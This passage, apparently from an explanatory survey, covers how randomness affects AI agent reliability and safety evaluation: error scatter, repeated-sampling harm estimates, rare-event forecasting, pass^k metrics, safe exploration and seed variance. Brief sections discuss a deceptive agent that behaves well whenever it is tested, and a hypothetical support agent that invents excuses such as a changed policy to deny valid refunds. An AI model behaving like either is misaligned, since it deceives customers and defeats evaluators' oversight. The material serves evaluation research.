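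Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original data. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, error incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. They then calculated four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The larger models varied less overall, even where a greater share of their remaining error was scattered. Variance itself is therefore a better measure than incoherence of whether an agent is becoming erratic.

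This objection applies less to the finding about length. The ratio rose on questions that took longer, even though accuracy fell on them and a loss of accuracy would normally lower the ratio. On GPQA, variance also grew in absolute terms, and faster than bias. It is unclear whether long reasoning causes the scatter. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support. Longer runs of the same question would then disagree more than shorter ones because of the question itself.

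### What the experiments say about future risk

Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets absorbed in French poetry while the reactor melts down. Critics doubt that such tests can support this forecast.

One reason is that bias is measured as the distance from a known target, such as the correct option or a set of passed software tests. The open-ended safety questions had no such target, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. They acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals and hidden objectives, which are central to the worry about misaligned AI.

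Another limitation is that the tests gave the agent little opportunity to learn the wrong goal. The researchers distinguish two kinds of bias, one caused by failing to meet the training objective and the other by an objective that designers specified badly. They believe their tasks had no meaningful amount of the second kind. They expect it to dominate when the objective is badly specified, because greater capability would reduce the other errors. Their forecast therefore doesn't cover an agent that has learned to satisfy a flawed reward.

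Critics also point out that a deceptive agent could behave well whenever someone tests it. The researchers reply that such an agent would show bias because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct if the evaluator observes the runs in which the agent acts on its hidden goal. If the agent behaves well in every observed run, the evaluator has no error to divide into bias and variance.

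The researchers defend the extrapolation by noting that trends in the training error of small models have often held for much larger ones. They trust such measurements more than thought experiments. But in their own data, the trend with model size differs between easy and hard questions and between model families, so it is a weak basis for extrapolation. The trend with length is more regular and gives some reason to expect scattered errors on long tasks.

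### Evidence from newer models

Two studies of newer models provide indirect checks, although neither calculates error incoherence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in a general assistance set and an airline customer service set. They scored consistency on a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)², which would give the consistent agent 1 and the scattered agent 0.36. Scores were low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This partly supports the claim that scale alone doesn't remove scatter. However, an agent that always fails also scores 1, so some small models may look consistent because they reliably fail.

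*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026 on 100 difficult programming tasks, with five runs per task and partial credit. The table gives the top three models' scores out of 100.

| Model | Average score | Average of best run in five | Average standard deviation within a task | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
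|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 80.9 | 13.6 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 16.9 | 25 | 1 |

Much of the credit the models lost was lost in every run. Claude Opus 5.5 fell 32.7 points short of full marks on average and 19.1 points short in its best run of five. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures are 36.3 and 28.6. The benchmark's designers selected tasks that current models find hard, which makes repeated failure more likely, but the results show that errors on long programming tasks aren't always mainly scattered.

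The two models that took the fewest steps, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, also varied least within a task. That fits the finding about length, but the evidence is weak because there are only seven models and they differ in many other ways.

An agent's average score can be stable even when its individual runs vary widely. Claude Fable 5.1's results on the same task varied the most of the seven models, but its total score was the steadiest because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that a user who can check several attempts would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would value GPT-6 Astra's reliability.

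### Which kind of error is worse

Taking the majority answer from several runs reduces scattered errors. With five independent runs of the scattered agent, at least three must be wrong for the majority answer to be wrong, which happens 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single run. With nine runs, the figure is about 2 per cent. The consistent agent still fails on the same fifth of tasks, however many times it is run.

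Voting doesn't help after an irreversible action. If the first run deletes a database, it stays deleted even if the next four runs would have kept it. Hägele and colleagues call ensembling impractical for agents acting in the world, where usually nobody can reset the situation between attempts. An operator can still ask for several proposed actions and compare them before carrying any out, but must do this before every dangerous step.

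Consistent errors are easier to reproduce. Once a tester has found the task that the consistent agent fails, every run shows the fault, and a single repair may remove it. But the fault is hard to find, because agreement between runs looks like a sign that the answer is right. In 8,000 runs of four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that 82 to 87 per cent of answers were correct on tasks where a model took at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41 to 65 per cent on tasks where it took four or more. On hard tasks the pattern reversed, and 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently ended in a wrong answer. Only a check against something outside the agent, such as the order database, would catch those errors.

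Consistent errors also affect every copy at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent all receive the same task each day, chosen at random from the five. With the scattered agent, about 200 copies fail every day, give or take 13. With the consistent agent, all 1,000 fail on about one day in five and none fail on the other days. The average is 200 a day in both cases, but a company that can handle 200 wrong refunds a day may not be able to handle 1,000. Backup copies are also less useful when errors are consistent. Three copies of the scattered agent all fail 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for three copies of the consistent agent. An operator can turn scattered errors into shared ones by giving every copy the same seed and input.

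Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though some questions may have leaked into the training data.

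A backup agent is less useful when its failures correlate with those of the agent it backs up. If two agents each fail 20 per cent of the time, both fail at once 4 per cent of the time when their failures are independent, but 12 per cent of the time when the correlation is 0.5. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models' failures overlap instead of relying on differences in company or design.

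Shared errors also harm the same people repeatedly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that systems built from the same components tend to exclude the same individuals. A screening program that errs at random may reject a job applicant whom the next program accepts, but if all the programs share the fault that caused the rejection, they will all reject that applicant.

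### Random steps towards a fixed goal

An agent can consistently pursue a bad goal even if its individual steps are random. Suppose a support agent has learned to avoid paying refunds. When a customer makes a valid claim, it chooses at random between asking for another receipt, transferring the case and claiming that the policy has changed. Its next action is hard to predict, but the customer never gets the refund.

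The agent's error incoherence depends on what the evaluator scores. If the evaluator scores only whether the customer was paid, the outcome is the same in every run and the incoherence is 0. If the evaluator instead scores the choice of action, with paying the refund as the right one, the squared rule gives an error of 2, a squared bias of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3, so the incoherence is one third. With a longer list of excuses it would approach one half, although the agent would still keep the money every time. An evaluator looking for a consistent bad goal should therefore score the outcomes of runs as well as the actions taken.

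## Estimating how often a randomised agent does harm

After deciding which outcomes count as harm, an evaluator estimates the harm rate, the probability that one use of the agent ends in such an outcome. Many safety tests send each hazardous request to a model once and record whether it refuses. If the model samples its answers, it may not refuse the same request the next time.

### One run per request

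In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often the verdict on a request changes from run to run. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model, the judge, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

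Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. The next table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
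| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 12.6 | 18.4 |

Sampling can't explain the changes at temperature 0. Some come from rounding and some from the judge.

These percentages measure how consistent the labels were, not how often the models did harm. Some labels changed only between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. Stability also varied by type of request. In a rough sort by keyword, 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, but none of the requests about self-harm were. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, where the labels were least stable. Larsen suspects this was because the answers were less coherent, not because the models were safer.

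Sampling a model's answer to the same request many times can reveal harmful answers that a single run misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 sampled answers. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

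More runs can also change which model looks safer. At first, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes similar reversals among models that had looked about equally safe in a test with few runs per prompt.

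### Noise from the judge

Automated judges also make errors. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers from two of the models. They agreed on 89.1 per cent of the answers, but the Llama judge labelled 5.6 per cent as full compliance and the Claude judge 8.3 per cent. The estimated harm rate was therefore about 50 per cent higher with the Claude judge.

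A judge can label identical texts differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer five times to 154 of the requests, but the Claude judge labelled the five copies inconsistently for 9 of them. At least 9 of the model's 81 changed verdicts at that temperature therefore resulted from the judge's inconsistency. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 request in 643. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

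False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If a model gives 10,000 harmless answers to a request, the judge has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one. An evaluator who counts requests with at least one flagged answer should therefore have people check the flagged answers. Missed harm matters too, because an evaluator can count a trial as harmless only if the judge would have flagged any harm.

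### How many runs to make

Larsen also tested how many answers it takes to find a model's usual label for a request. For each request to Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common label among the 20 answers as correct and checked how often a smaller sample gave the same label. A single answer did so 92.5 per cent of the time, three answers 95.1 per cent and ten answers 97.8 per cent. Larsen then compared single answers with the most common label among five seeds at the same temperature. They matched 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

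Larsen therefore advises one run with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten if the evaluator mixes temperatures. This is sensible for finding a model's most common verdict, but not for estimating how often it does harm. A model that complies once in 20 runs counts as refusing, because it usually refuses. If a request has a 2 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, an evaluator will see no harmful answer 94 per cent of the time with three runs and 82 per cent of the time with ten, and needs 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

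### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent with harm rate p goes through n independent trials. The chance that none of them ends in harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is ln 20 (about 2.996), rounded. The result is a 95 per cent upper confidence limit, meaning that if the true harm rate were any higher, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would show no harm.

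| Clean trials | Upper limit on the harm rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 527,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is accurate only for large n. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, uses samples this small. It runs each attack four times per task and warns that four runs without a successful attack don't establish safety.

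The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate of harm, because an agent that never does harm would also complete all n trials without any. If one of the n trials ends in harm, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Sampling can never bring the limit to zero, so showing that the rate is zero would take a proof.

The operator also needs the chance of at least one failure in n uses, which is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

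With a harm rate of 0.001 per use, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 63 per cent after 1,000 uses and 95 per cent after 3,000. For n uses with harm rate p, this chance is approximately np when np is small, but the approximation fails once np approaches 1. Angell and colleagues use it for a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and get 1. That is the average number of harmful answers per day. The chance of at least one is 63 per cent, so about 37 per cent of days would have none.

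### When trials are not independent

An evaluator can collect 3,000 trials by sending 3,000 different requests once each or 30 requests 100 times each. The second method gives much less information about new requests. Suppose one request in 20 always leads to harm and the others never do, so the harm rate is 5 per cent. A random set of 30 requests has a 21 per cent chance of including none that lead to harm, in which case no harm occurs in any of the 3,000 trials. The formula would then give an upper limit of 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of the true rate. Counting the 30 requests as the independent trials gives a limit of 9.5 per cent.

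Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general rule for averages. With M independently chosen tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

τ²/M + q/(NM),

where τ² is the variance of the true success probability between tasks and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. In their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gave 0.025, making the result look about three times as precise as it was.

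*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran 281 successful coding-agent solutions under restrictions, and none lost its passing verdict. But the solutions came from only 110 tasks. The paper calculates that even a clean result on all 91 tasks in its pool that used the programming language Go would leave an upper limit of 3.24 per cent on the rate of lost verdicts, assuming the tasks were independent. It therefore does not treat its clean result as assurance of safety.

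Trials can also fail to be independent in other ways. If an evaluator reuses one seed, or the agent carries memories from one trial into the next, a thousand trials may provide much less information than a thousand independent ones. In use, people who receive a refusal often try again, and attackers choose the requests most likely to succeed. Among Larsen's requests that produced full compliance at least once in the 20 settings, the median expected number of attempts before success was two. This figure excludes requests that never succeeded, but it shows why an average over requests can badly understate the danger from a persistent user.

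### Forecasting the worst request

A test of 1,000 requests probably won't include the most dangerous of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the first group to the second. They begin with each request's own probability p of producing the bad output, which can be informative even when no bad output appears in the test. They then convert it into a score,

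ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the top end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in n exceeds, Q(n), is the point where S equals 1/n. Substituting this into the equation gives

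Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

For example, suppose one test request in 100 has at least a 0.000001 probability of producing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.0001 probability. The line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

| One request in | Score | Probability of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
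| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The score rises by the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The operator should therefore expect 100,000 requests to include one that produces the bad output about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers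 false confidence. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from a model's token probabilities without sampling. But a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the probability of a harmful answer to the worst request would exceed one half.

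The total risk across all requests also matters, because it can be high even when the worst single request is very unlikely to produce a bad output. If the requests' probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is 95 per cent for 100,000 requests at 0.00003 each. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

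Because the line depends on only ten scores, a slightly different test set can change the forecast considerably. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, but a popular service receives billions of requests. The most serious limit is that the method assumes future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request seeking hateful content, the most effective rewording raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. If users phrase their requests differently from the test set, the forecast could be wrong by several powers of ten.

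### Probabilities too small to sample

Jones and colleagues need an estimate of p for each request, but direct sampling will probably produce no examples of the harmful output if p is far below one over the number of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers. They measured how often greedy decoding would choose a certain token given a prompt of randomly drawn tokens. They ran about four billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

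Researchers have compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then weights each result to correct for the change. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to its internal values or token scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version of activation extrapolation splits each list of internal values into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 runs into more than four billion artificial samples.

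Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the output. A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and that treating them as independent mainly leads to overestimates of rare events. It instead approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. For example, six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure, give a probability of one in a million.

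Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers in larger models. They made an unsafe version of each model by steering it, sampled answers from that version, and multiplied each harmful answer by the weight

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces it about 100 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the answer.

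The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and a poorly chosen unsafe version makes the estimates unreliable. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length, not on agents.

Newer methods remove some of these requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but regularly shift computation towards partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates, without access to a model's internals, how often its answers use extreme amounts of resources. In tests on ten open-weight and two frontier models, the estimates varied substantially with the distribution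 of prompts. A rare-event probability therefore means little unless the evaluator states which prompts it covers.

### Agents that have to succeed every time

Evaluators of agents on long tasks use two measures of repeated trials. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability s and independent attempts, they are

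pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ and pass^k = sᵏ.

Running each task repeatedly distinguishes an agent that fails any given task one time in five from an agent that always fails the same fifth of tasks.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Consistent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If an agent succeeds in c of N recorded runs of a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate is 22 per cent. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33 per cent, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task separately and then average the results. Applying the shortcut to the consistent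 agent's overall score would again give 33 per cent instead of 80.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software repairs, with ten runs per task and configuration. An agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. The agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts (pass@5) was 52.9 per cent, and its chance of solving it all five times (pass^5) was 15.5 per cent.

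The gap is even larger on business tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 tasks such as changing bookings and processing refunds, with 20 attempts at each. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7 per cent of attempts, solving 89.4 per cent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 per cent every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts and solved 47.5 per cent of tasks every time. If its failures had been spread evenly over all tasks, it would have solved only about 0.03 per cent of them every time, so it is reliable on nearly half of the tasks and much less reliable on the rest.

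A failed task isn't necessarily harmful, since the agent may have done nothing rather than, say, refunded the wrong customer. The researchers sorted failed runs by their main fault, and one category was a completed change that left the records wrong. This was the main fault in 2.0 per cent of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The two models had almost the same success rate, but such errors occurred in about 0.7 per cent of all Claude Opus 5's runs and 2.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The true figures may be higher, since a run that failed mainly for another reason could also have changed the wrong record.

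Harm may also appear only late in a run. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations that averaged 14.7 turns, many of them with simulated users who adapted their requests to the agent's replies. Agents carried out prohibited actions at rates from 2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58 per cent for Mistral Large 3, and some agents did so only after several safe steps. These users were trying to cause harm, so the rates don't apply to ordinary customers. The results still show that an evaluator should treat the whole conversation as one trial, because its turns are not independent.

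Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent. They calculate safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. In their customer service tests, which ran 26 tasks five times each, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. Even if an agent committed no severe violation on 26 independent tasks, the upper limit on its rate of severe violations would be about 11 per cent. The repeat runs would hardly lower that limit if the danger depended mainly on the task.

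## Randomness and chaos while the agent is learning

The refund agent and the walking robots had finished training before anyone tested them. An agent that is still learning also takes some actions at random to discover better ones, and some of the random actions are dangerous. A common scheme, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value the rest of the time.

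### Planning for one's own noise

In a standard teaching example, the agent moves on a grid of squares. It starts in one bottom corner and has to reach the other, with ten squares of cliff between them. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff.

With ε = 0.1, the agent moves in a random direction one step in ten, and one direction in four leads over the edge. Each step beside the cliff has a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall, so the chance of falling within ten such steps is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. Walking one row further back takes two extra steps. If the agent on that row steps back after any slip towards the edge, it falls only when it slips twice in a row, which happens on about 0.6 per cent of trips. The extra steps lower the agent's score by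 2 points, but the falls they prevent would lower it by more than 20 points on average.

Two well-known learning methods settle on different routes here. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new situation s′, they move Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′.
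- Sarsa uses r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the agent arrives at an edge square eight steps from the goal. Going right is worth −8 there, going up or left −10, and stepping off the cliff −113 (100 for the fall and 13 for walking the route again). Q-learning always uses −8, the highest of these values. Sarsa uses the value of whichever action the agent takes next, which averages 0.925 × (−8) + 0.05 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−113), or about −10.7. The agent's random moves account for the difference of 2.7 at that square, and Sarsa's estimates include such a loss all along the edge.

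Q-learning therefore learns the edge route, as if the agent would later act without noise, and the agent keeps falling off while the noise lasts. Sarsa learns a longer route away from the cliff and collects more reward during training. If the designers then switch the noise off, the edge route is better, and if they reduce ε gradually, both methods eventually learn it. An agent should plan using the policy it will act with, including its randomness.

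The way a learner randomises also matters. SAC, one of the algorithms that produced chaotic walkers, adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which keeps the agent from settling too early on a mediocre policy. Like Sarsa, it values a situation by the actions its random policy would take there. Algorithms that train a deterministic policy need noise from outside. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, a learner of this kind found a good policy and then gradually lost it, and stronger noise made the loss worse. SAC declined in the same way with added outside noise, but not when it only adjusted its own entropy. The evidence is one learning curve per setting.

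### Exploring with fewer accidents

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent walking robots learned from hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes, where falls do no harm. But policies often perform best when they train on the task they will later do, and a real robot that falls can break or injure a bystander.

One precaution is to correct a dangerous action before the machine carries it out. *CAPSULE* (2026) tests a learner that does this on simulated robots, with a million training steps and five seeds per method. On a one-legged hopping robot, this learner broke the safety limits less often than any other method tested. The method that broke them most often earned more reward because it ignored the limits, so a designer who looked only at reward would have preferred the more dangerous method.

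Another precaution is a trusted fallback. In Daneshmand and colleagues' method, the designers define a safe region, such as postures close to upright standing, and a separate recovery controller steers the robot back whenever it leaves that region. The region is deliberately small, so the controller intervenes far more often than the robot would have fallen. On three simulated robots, with ten seeds each, the method cut the number of falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with the standard algorithm PPO, and the final reward was as high or higher. The comparison assumes that a working recovery controller is available, and on one robot 8.7 per cent of that controller's interventions still ended in a fall.

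A fallback can also distort what the agent learns. PPO makes actions more likely if high rewards follow them, but it assumes that the learner chose those actions, which is false when the recovery controller chose them. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore leave the recovery controller's choices out of the update but still count the rewards of the whole run. This trains the learner to do well together with its fallback, so they assume that the operator will leave the fallback on after training. If the operator removed it, the agent would act under a different policy from the one it had planned for, which was also the mistake in the cliff example.

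*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) shows how much a fallback can help a half-trained agent control a pendulum. The fallback always reaches the goal, but inefficiently, with an average return (total reward) of −373.

| Stage of training | Goal reached, learner alone | Goal reached, with fallback | Actions chosen by fallback | Return, learner alone | Return, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
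| Early | 0% | 100% | 99.5% | −1,096 | −372 |
| Middle | 0% | 100% | 92.0% | −703 | −254 |
| Late | 77% | 100% | 88.3% | −341 | −215 |

In the late stage, the learner chose fewer than one action in eight, yet the combination did better than either part alone.

Some methods have a proven safety guarantee. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, every policy the agent tries during its main exploration stage is safe. The guarantee doesn't cover an earlier phase, in which the agent estimates how its environment works and each policy may break the safety limits by a bounded amount. The length of that phase grows roughly with the square of the number of possible situations, which is enormous for a robot with cameras.

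### Same training, different seed

In training, a seed usually fixes the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples, and in trial-and-error learning it also fixes the exploratory actions. The seed therefore still affects the agent's behaviour after training, even if the finished policy is deterministic.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies, differing only in their random seed, to imitate an expert taxi driver who completes five jobs without running out of fuel. 82 of the policies completed all five jobs with certainty and behaved identically. The researchers established this with a model checker rather than from sampled runs. A model checker is a program that works out every situation a policy can reach and how probable it is. They then gave five of the identical policies longer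 shifts. The table shows the probability of completing every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expert's examples ended after five jobs, so the policies' behaviour on a sixth job depended partly on the seed. No test on five jobs could have told these policies apart, so an evaluator has to test them in situations that the training didn't cover. The majority vote was a better choice than a policy picked at random, but it also failed at eight jobs, whereas an optimal policy can complete ten.

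Language models trained with different random seeds can have similar average scores. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent for three training runs of an agent that does machine-learning work, and 44, 42 and 43 per cent on less familiar tasks. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to find items on a computer screen, three runs scored within 0.9 percentage points of each other on every benchmark. In both papers, the runs started from the same partly trained model and differed only in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

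Other training runs vary more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model), changing only the seed, and tested the resulting models with greedy decoding. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a test of 1,000 questions. The paper concluded that it had been reporting differences between training recipes that were too small for its test to detect.

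Safety can also vary with the training seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 per cent of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. Fine-tuning made every model less safe, whatever the seed, so a single run could show that safety fell but not reliably by how much.

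Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied which harmful requests a model refuses rather than how many. They compared 150 small models and corrected for sampling noise. When two models shared pretraining, the long first stage of training, and differed only in the seed for later training, their refusal patterns had a correlation of 0.984. With a different pretraining seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered it only a little further, to 0.779.

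Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more with its original seed. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds. The two new runs used the same hardware and software, so the difference between them must have come from numerical variation. Recording the seed is therefore not enough to recreate a trained model, and a developer who retrains one should repeat the safety tests, even if the data and seed are unchanged.

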